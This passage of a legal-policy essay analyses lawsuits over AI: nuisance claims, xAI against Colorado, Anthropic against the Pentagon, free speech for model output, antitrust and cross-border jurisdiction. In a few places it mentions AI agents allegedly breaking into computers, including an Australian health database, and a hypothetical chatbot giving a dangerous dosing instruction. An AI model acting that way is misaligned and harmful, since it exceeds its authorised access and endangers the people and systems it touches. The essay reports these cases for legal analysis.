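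The plaintiffs can reply that the 2025 law does not permit anyone to create a nuisance. California's Supreme Court held in 1999 that a statute shields a business from the Unfair Competition Law only if it explicitly allows the conduct or bars the claim.

They can also argue that American judges step aside only when Congress has given a regulator the job. In 2011 the US Supreme Court stopped several states from suing power companies over greenhouse gases under federal nuisance law, because Congress had already assigned the regulation of those emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency, which had the expertise. Congress has given no agency comparable power over the training of AI models. Judges have dealt with dangerous products for centuries without waiting for a regulator, and a legislature that dislikes the result can change the law, as Germany's parliament did after the ruling on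 the insulin plant.

This reply is a better argument for hearing the case than for granting the order the nonprofits want. A judge can decide whether a company let its agents break into other people's computers and whether it should have contained them, because these are ordinary negligence questions. But nuisance law gives a judge no way to weigh the benefits of superintelligence, which does not yet exist, when deciding whether humanity should build it at all. The plaintiffs could still obtain internal test results and incident reports if the suit survives the first attempts to dismiss it.

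A settlement would avoid some of the objections. Florida could agree with OpenAI on independent testing before each release, and a judge would only have to approve and enforce the agreement. This might even suit a developer that wants to slow down, because a court order is safer than a private understanding between competitors. Chatbot users have sued four companies for allegedly agreeing to slow down, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. But the settlement would bind only OpenAI, which would have little reason to accept a delay that its rivals did not share.

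## Rights claims brought by AI companies

AI companies also have constitutional rights, and in 2026 two of them sued governments on that basis. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, wanted to avoid a state's rules on discrimination. Anthropic wanted to stop the Pentagon from punishing it after it insisted on limits of its own.

### xAI against Colorado

In May 2024 Colorado became the first US state to pass a comprehensive AI law. It covered systems that play a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Their developers had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, publish a summary of how they managed the risk, and report any discrimination they discovered to the state's attorney general. The law also covered indirect discrimination, and each violation could cost $20,000.

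The law was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. On 9 April xAI asked a federal court to block it. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) relies on several parts of the US Constitution:

- Grok's answers are speech, and the state may not make a company change them or publish statements about bias that it would rather not make.
- A state may not regulate business in the rest of the country, but this law applied wherever an AI system affected a Colorado resident. xAI has no office there.
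- Terms such as "historical discrimination" were too vague for a company to know what the law required.
- The law treated people unequally, because it exempted the use of AI to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

xAI had little trouble with standing. A company that a statute regulates can usually sue before the statute takes effect, provided it has a well-founded fear that the state will enforce it. Hunt, who feared OpenAI's products in Hawaii, had to show that an injury was "certainly impending". A developer can therefore challenge a safety rule earlier and more easily than a member of the public can challenge the lack of one.

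On 24 April the Justice Department (2026) joined the case on xAI's side, using the equal protection argument. It argued that the law would cause discrimination, because a bank afraid of liability would adjust applicants' scores by race. For example, if the bank's software approved 70% of white loan applicants and 50% of Black applicants, the bank would, on this argument, adjust the scores until the gap disappeared.

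But the bank could also look for the cause of the gap. If the software marks down everyone who has recently moved house, and moving is a poor predictor of repayment, the bank can drop that factor for all applicants. The statute also covered only "unlawful" differences in treatment or impact, which leaves room to argue that it allowed a gap with a good business reason. The exemption for diversity programmes was harder to defend because, although it didn't require them, it favoured one purpose over others.

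### How the law disappeared

No judge ruled on xAI's claims. Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement, and on 27 April a magistrate judge ordered him not to enforce the law until 14 days after a ruling on an injunction that xAI had not yet requested. On 14 May, five weeks after xAI sued, the governor signed a replacement law. According to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and applies from 1 January 2027 to automated tools used for consequential decisions.

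Holland & Knight (2026) link the change to months of legal and political pressure. The lawsuit probably hurried the legislators, since when xAI sued, the session was about to end and nobody had introduced a bill to amend the law. But before the lawsuit, the governor had signed the original law with "reservations", he and the attorney general had within weeks promised to revise it, and the legislature had postponed it once.

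The pause in enforcement also covers any replacement law passed in the same session. xAI has until 28 days after the state finishes writing detailed rules to request its injunction, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *xAI v. Weiser* showed no such request by mid-November. If nothing changes, the new law will take effect in January while the attorney general is unable to enforce it. Job applicants like Derek Mobley can still sue under the older civil rights statutes.

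### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, was about a contract. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department asked for a new term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

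On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no defence contractor could do business with the company. The formal supply-chain risk designation followed on 3 March.

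The department relied on two procurement laws. Congress lets only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, hear challenges under one of them, so Anthropic sued both there and in a federal district court in California.

Judge Rita Lin, who is also hearing Mobley's case, ruled for Anthropic in California on 27 August. A claimant who alleges retaliation for speech must show that the speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same anyway. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Lin held that it had not proved this:

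1. Anthropic's two restrictions had been in place for years, during which the department gave the company a top-secret clearance and praised its work.
2. Nobody mentioned a supply-chain risk until the disagreement reached the press. The department's memo then justified the label by citing Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".
3. An official told Anthropic just after the designation that a deal was very close, which made little sense if the department feared sabotage.
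4. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people cannot inspect.

She also found that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond beforehand, and that the company did not fit the statute's definition of a risk. She stressed that the department could still buy AI from any supplier it chose.

### Why the appeals court disagreed

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the majority's reasoning, which differs from Lin's on several points:

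| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Government action | The president's ban, the ban on contractors and one designation | Exclusion of Claude from the department's supply chain |
| Who can be a "risk" | An adversary who might sabotage a system | "Any person" who might manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
| Does motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
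| No hearing beforehand | Unlawful | Lawful, because of the need to act quickly |

Much of the difference comes from the statutes. The appeals judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute. The government's actions differed too. A refused contract term explains why a department would stop using a product, but not why a firm that sells boots to the army should not use Claude for its accounts.

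The two courts drew opposite conclusions about the government's motive from much of the same record. Lin's conclusion has better support, because the memo itself cites the press coverage.

The majority's reading of "manipulate" could affect every developer. Anthropic pointed out that it has no access to Claude once the department is running it. The majority answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the department needs new versions. But all developers shape their models through training, including to make them refuse dangerous requests. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law covered only deceptive or subversive acts and warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's terms or risk the same label.

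Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government, defends the opposite view. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses. That is a good reason to choose another supplier, but it does not explain the president's ban at agencies with no military role.

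On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed three rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. The exclusion stands in the meantime. In April, the same court refused to suspend it, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in military supply during a war.

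Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not keep AI out of mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The company is defending its own speech and contracts, and Hegseth told it that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, so the case would not help an American whose messages are read by a rival's model. Anthropic's limits also depend on the department keeping its promises, because the company cannot see how the department uses Claude or block a forbidden use.

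### Is a model's answer speech?

Both courts agreed that Amodei's public statements are protected speech. Whether Claude's or Grok's answers are protected is a separate question, and it matters much more to anyone who wants laws or courts to limit AI models.

Developers argue that they choose the training texts and tune the answers, much as an editor shapes a newspaper. xAI cites *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case in which the Supreme Court treated social media companies' choices about which posts to show as expression. In the same case, however, Justice Amy Coney Barrett doubted whether a choice that a company leaves to an AI tool is still a person's expression. Her doubt could extend to Grok, since nobody at xAI chooses its individual answers.

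xAI also argues that users have a right to receive information, which avoids the problem of finding a human author. The Supreme Court held in 1965 that Americans could receive communist propaganda by post without having to ask the authorities for it, although the foreign senders had no constitutional rights of their own.

The weak point in both arguments is that people use models to take actions as well as to produce text. A state can punish an employer for discriminating by putting up a "whites only" sign, even though the sign consists of words. Similarly, a model's score that decides which nurses get an interview is part of hiring, and the commands a model generates to break into a hospital's computers are part of the break-in.

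Courts have mostly avoided the free speech question so far. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway declined at an early stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. In July 2026 xAI challenged a Minnesota law against AI tools that make realistic nude images of people, which carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. The Justice Department also backed xAI in this case (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On 4 September the judge refused an injunction without considering whether the law violated free speech, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI had waited nearly three months after the law passed before suing. It has appealed.

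If higher courts do protect model output, the effect on safety measures will depend on what they regulate. Rules about what a model may say would be the most vulnerable to challenge. American judges apply "strict scrutiny" to laws that single out speech for its content, so the state must prove that it has a compelling reason and that no less restrictive rule would work. Few laws survive this test. Florida's request that ChatGPT stop using first-person language is clearly open to such a challenge, because it dictates how the chatbot phrases its answers.

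xAI is challenging a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, calls the law modest but thinks the case is worth following because it previews constitutional arguments. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which campaigns for free speech, has told the appeals court that judges should review such laws leniently because accurate information about a product helps the public. A broad win for xAI could endanger California's 2025 law on frontier developers' safety plans.

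Limits on training and orders to contain AI agents should be the safest from free speech challenges, because they apply regardless of what the model would later output. Similarly, a newspaper has to obey the fire code even if closing its printing works stops the next edition. Developers would reply that the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on paper and ink in 1983 because it singled out the press. They would also argue that the pretrial halt the San Francisco plaintiffs need would block a model's output before it exists, a restraint that American courts almost never allow for publications. The plaintiffs' best answer would be to base their request on the break-ins rather than on what chatbots output.

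### The suit against slowing down

Another lawsuit challenges restraint that the companies might adopt voluntarily. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business on 18 September 2026, claiming that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. This is an antitrust claim rather than a rights claim, but free speech is part of the defence.

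The subscribers have to prove an agreement. If four companies each decide to slow down after reading one another's essays, they have probably broken no law. Competitors may also campaign together for a law that would restrain them all, because the right to petition the government protects such lobbying even if the law would reduce competition. Most of the executives' public statements fall under one of these rules, but private emails fixing a date for a joint pause would not.

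If the subscribers found such emails, the companies could hardly rely on safety as a defence. In 1978 a society of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that the society's ban on competitive bidding prevented cheap and dangerous buildings. The court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so the engineers could not defend their rule by claiming that competition itself was unsafe. Developers who agreed to delay their models because racing is dangerous would be making nearly the same argument.

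Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work did not have to wait for one. The suit gives lawyers at all four companies a reason to be cautious about such talks, but it does not stop one company from acting alone, as OpenAI did when it began its pause two days later.

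## Which courts can reach developers abroad

xAI and Anthropic could bring their claims at home. Most people whom an American or Chinese model might harm live in other countries, and neither the United States nor China belongs to the ECHR. Suppose a chatbot that a company trained in California tells a man in Porto to take a dangerous dose of a medicine, and he ends up in hospital. After trying the Portuguese courts, he could complain in Strasbourg about Portugal, which had no say in how the company trained the model.

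### Why six young people could sue only Portugal

In 2020 six young Portuguese people tried to hold other countries responsible for harm they suffered at home. They complained to the European Court of Human Rights about the greenhouse gas emissions of Portugal and 32 other states, including Germany, Russia and the United Kingdom. According to Columbia Law School's *On the Duarte Agostinho Decision* (2024), they blamed these emissions for heatwaves and wildfires, and relied on the rights to life and private life and on the bans on inhuman treatment and discrimination.

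Under the ECHR, a state normally owes duties only to people on its own territory. The main exceptions are when it controls foreign territory, as an occupying army does, or when its officials control a person abroad, for instance by arresting them. In the Grand Chamber case *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024), six applicants living in Portugal asked the European Court of Human Rights to hold that the other 32 states also owed them duties because of the "exceptional circumstances" of climate change. None of those states controlled any part of Portugal or any of the applicants.

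The judges refused because a state has to control the person, and it is not enough that its decisions affect his health or home. The court had applied the same principle in 2020 to a Syrian family who had asked the Belgian embassy in Beirut for visas and been turned down. As Landmark Chambers explains, the effect of a national decision on people living abroad did not by itself bring them within Belgium's jurisdiction. In the emissions case, the judges also worried that a government could end up owing duties to people almost anywhere in the world, because emissions affect everyone.

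The complaint against Portugal failed instead because the six applicants had gone straight to Strasbourg without using the Portuguese courts, a point that Cornerstone Barristers' *Duarte Agostinho v Portugal* (2024) emphasises.

The best counterargument is that only the state where a danger originates can stop it. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights accepted this for environmental harm in 2017, and the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child did so in 2021, in a complaint by children including Greta Thunberg. Neither body can help the man in Porto, because the United States has not ratified the treaties they enforce. Portugal could hardly sue on his behalf either, because the United States withdrew its general consent to cases at the International Court of Justice in the 1980s.

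The ruling also limits claims within Europe. If the chatbot came from Google DeepMind in London, the man could not bring a case against Britain at the European Court of Human Rights, although the British dialysis patient could. He might do better in the national courts of the country where the developer is based, since German judges heard a Peruvian farmer's claim against the German energy company RWE.

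He can also sue the Californian company in Portugal, because European courts will generally hear a claim over an injury that happened in their country. From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply a new directive that treats software, including AI, as a product. The maker of a defective product is liable for injuries without proof of fault, and if the maker is outside the EU, the victim may be able to claim from its importer or representative instead. He could get compensation this way, but he would not get an order about the company's next model.

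### Meta in the Kenyan courts

Claimants in Kenya have gone further with constitutional claims against a foreign technology company. Kenya's 2010 constitution binds "all persons", including companies, and lets anyone sue in the public interest. Article 165 lets the High Court decide whether someone has violated or threatened a fundamental right. A Kenyan claimant can therefore sue a company directly for violating the right to life, which nobody can do at the European Court of Human Rights.

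Meta faces three main suits:

| Who sued | What they allege | Latest stage |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Motaung, a South African who moderated Facebook posts in Nairobi (May 2022) | Human trafficking, poor mental health support and obstruction of a trade union | Court postponed a ruling in February 2026 |
| About 185 other moderators (March 2023) | Unfair dismissal, and an instruction to a new contractor not to hire them | Court postponed a ruling in February 2026 |
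| Two Ethiopians and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan campaign group (December 2022) | Facebook's algorithms spread hatred during the war in northern Ethiopia | Hearing on new evidence due on 12 November 2026 |

The moderators worked for a contractor called Sama. Some told the Associated Press that they had to watch horrific material eight hours a day for about $414 a month, according to ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*. Another 30 have sued for 3.6 billion shillings, about $28 million, as Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*.

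In *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024), the Court of Appeal of Kenya let two suits by moderators against Meta continue. According to the judgment, Meta argued that it was an American company with no real or virtual presence in Kenya and that the Kenyan constitution did not apply to it. Motaung's lawyer answered that Facebook had millions of Kenyan users and that Meta paid Kenya's tax on digital services. The ruling concerned where the moderators could sue, and no court has yet decided whether Meta violated their rights.

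The Ethiopian suit is closer to a claim over a dangerous AI system. Facebook posts accused Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor, of links to a rebel group. In November 2021, three weeks after the first post, a group of men followed him home and shot him dead. His son Abrham sued with Fisseha Tekle, an Amnesty International legal adviser whom other posts had falsely accused. They want Facebook to stop promoting viral hatred, hire enough moderators who know the local languages, and pay about $1.6 billion into a fund for victims. They rely on rights including life, dignity, privacy and equality (*Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC*, High Court of Kenya, 2025). Their equality claim is that Meta protected users in Africa less well than users elsewhere.

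Meta said that its terms of service required such disputes to go to an American court, but Justice Lawrence Mugambi rejected this on 3 April 2025. He based jurisdiction on the centre in Nairobi where moderators were reviewing Facebook posts when the claimants sued (Gathimba, 2026, *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*). Decisions made in Kenya had allegedly contributed to a death in Ethiopia, so a Kenyan court could examine them. He asked the chief justice to appoint a larger bench because of the case's importance, and Meta sought permission to appeal (Amnesty International, 2025).

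The judges have had much less success in making Meta do anything. Motaung needed 20 months to get permission to serve his claim on Meta abroad, according to Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*. In June 2023 a judge ordered psychiatric care for the moderators. Mediation failed that autumn, and in December the court refused to hold Meta in contempt. The Court of Appeal later set aside orders on the moderators' working conditions because the judge had in effect made a final decision at a preliminary stage, according to The Citizen's *Court of Appeal rules Facebook owner can be sued in Kenyan courts*. Four and a half years after Motaung sued, none of the three cases has reached trial.

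Meta also removed the link to Kenya that Mugambi relied on. In January 2023 it decided to close the Nairobi centre, and Sama stopped moderating that March. The closure did not end the Ethiopian case, because the centre was open when the claimants sued. Victims of later violence would need another connection to Kenya, such as Facebook's users and advertisers there. In April 2026 Sama said it would cut 1,108 jobs after losing further work from Meta, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Gathimba argues that the Kenyan government wants outsourcing jobs and has effectively taken Meta's side.

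AI developers use the same kind of labour. In 2021 OpenAI hired Sama to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that software could learn to recognise them. Kenyan courts could hear claims from Sama's workers over pay or psychological care. Those courts would have much weaker grounds for deciding how OpenAI trains its models, because on Mugambi's reasoning the court with the strongest grounds is the one where people made the decisions, which for OpenAI is in California.

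### Cisco and the Alien Tort Statute

Members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China banned in 1999, sued the technology company Cisco in California in 2011. They alleged that its engineers in San Jose had designed the Golden Shield surveillance system knowing that the Chinese authorities would use it to find, arrest and torture Falun Gong members.

They relied on the Alien Tort Statute, which lets federal courts hear a foreigner's civil claim over a violation of international law. Congress passed it in 1789, after an attack on a French diplomat and the arrest of a Dutch ambassador's servant had caused diplomatic trouble. Hardly anyone used it until 1980, when an appeals court let foreigners sue a foreign torturer. The Supreme Court then narrowed it case by case:

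- In 2004 it held that judges could allow new kinds of claim only for very clear and widely accepted rules of international law.
- In 2013 it excluded violations that took place outside the United States.
- In 2018 it excluded foreign companies as defendants.
- In 2021 it held that general corporate decisions made in America did not bring harm abroad within the statute.

The Cisco claimants had answers to all of these, since they were suing an American company over engineering done in California. They still lost, by six votes to three, when the US Supreme Court decided *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* on 23 June 2026. Justice Barrett wrote that judges may not create any new right to sue over violations of international law, because such cases affect foreign policy and only Congress can decide who may sue. Claimants can still sue over the three wrongs that lawyers recognised in the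 eighteenth century: piracy, offences against ambassadors and violations of safe conduct.

The claimants also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991. The court held by eight to one that the act covers people who subject someone to torture, but not those who help them do it.

The court did not decide whether the allegations were true. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, wrote that the majority had overruled the court's 2004 decision without admitting it. A former US war crimes ambassador, who had joined a brief for the victims, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court’s Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* (2026) that the ruling makes it easier for American technology companies to assist repression. The ruling does reduce their risk of civil liability, but export controls still apply. Few claimants had won final judgments under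 the statute, but many had obtained large settlements. Companies now have little reason to settle.

If a foreign government used an American frontier model to track down dissidents, the victims therefore could not sue the developer in a US court for violating international law. The man in Porto can sue in San Francisco because his claim doesn't depend on international law. He would be suing over a defective product, as Adam Raine's parents did, although the judge might dismiss the case if a trial in Portugal would be more convenient.

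US human rights treaties would not help either of them. The United States ratified the main UN treaty on civil and political rights in 1992, but declared that its guarantees were not "self-executing", meaning nobody can enforce them in court unless Congress passes a statute. Judgments of the International Court of Justice have the same limitation. In 2004 that court told the United States to review the convictions of Mexicans whom police had not informed of their right to contact their consulate, including José Medellín, who was on death row in Texas. In 2008 the Supreme Court agreed that the judgment bound the United States internationally, but held that it did not bind Texas, which executed Medellín that August.

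### Enforcing an order against a foreign developer

Winning against a foreign developer is only useful if the court can make it comply. How easily it can do so depends on what it orders:

| Order | Who can enforce it | How the company could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop offering the model in this country | The local court or regulator, through fines, app stores and internet providers | It cannot, except by leaving, which has the same effect |
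| Stop using residents' data, or stop supplying certain customers | The local court, if the company has assets there; local customers are easy to reach | Close its local offices and serve the country from abroad |
| Stop training a model in another country | In practice, the courts where the training takes place | Ignore the order and leave the market |

A ban on local deployment is the easiest to enforce, as Italy found when OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there in 2023. But people can still reach a blocked website through a connection in another country or, as with DeepSeek, download the model. A ban also does nothing against an attack from abroad. The AI agent that allegedly got into an Australian health database could have done so even if its developer had no customers in Australia.

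Courts and regulators can enforce an order about data or customers only against someone within their reach. The Irish regulator could fine Meta over its data transfers because Meta runs its European business from Dublin. If Meta had no assets in Europe, the regulator could not simply collect the money in California, whose law on recognising foreign money judgments excludes fines. The man in Porto would have a better chance of collecting there, because the same law covers ordinary damages. A court can also order a local hospital to stop using a model without the developer's cooperation.

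Courts in another country could block an order to stop training there, as happened with a Canadian order against Google. In 2017 Canada's Supreme Court ordered Google to remove from its search results worldwide the websites of a company that sold goods based on stolen designs. Within months a federal judge in California barred enforcement of the order in the United States, because an American statute protects search engines from liability for other people's content. Google still had to obey the order in Canada. An American judge would probably be even less willing to let a Portuguese court halt a training run in Texas.

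A European court could instead threaten the developer's business in Europe. Suppose the developer makes a profit of €1 billion a year there, and a court fines it €5 million for every day that it continues a training run in Texas. The fines would come to about €1.8 billion over a year, so leaving Europe would cost the company less than paying them. If stopping the run would cost it more worldwide than the €1 billion it would lose by leaving, it will leave and continue training. The court's leverage is therefore limited to what the European market and the company's assets there are worth. Kenya has far less leverage than the EU, and almost no country has any over a Chinese developer that does not sell abroad.

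Courts may have more power over a foreign developer's suppliers than over the developer itself. In February 2024 an appeal court in The Hague ordered the Dutch government to stop exporting F-35 fighter jet parts to Israel, because there was a clear risk that Israel would use the jets in serious violations of the laws of war. The court could restrict Dutch exports even though it had no power over Israel. The Netherlands is also home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and the government controls many of its exports. A claimant who wanted a court to restrict those exports would have to show a link between a machine sold to a chipmaker in Taiwan and a particular developer's dangerous model. That link is much less direct than the one between a spare part and a fighter jet, and the same machine also makes chips for phones.
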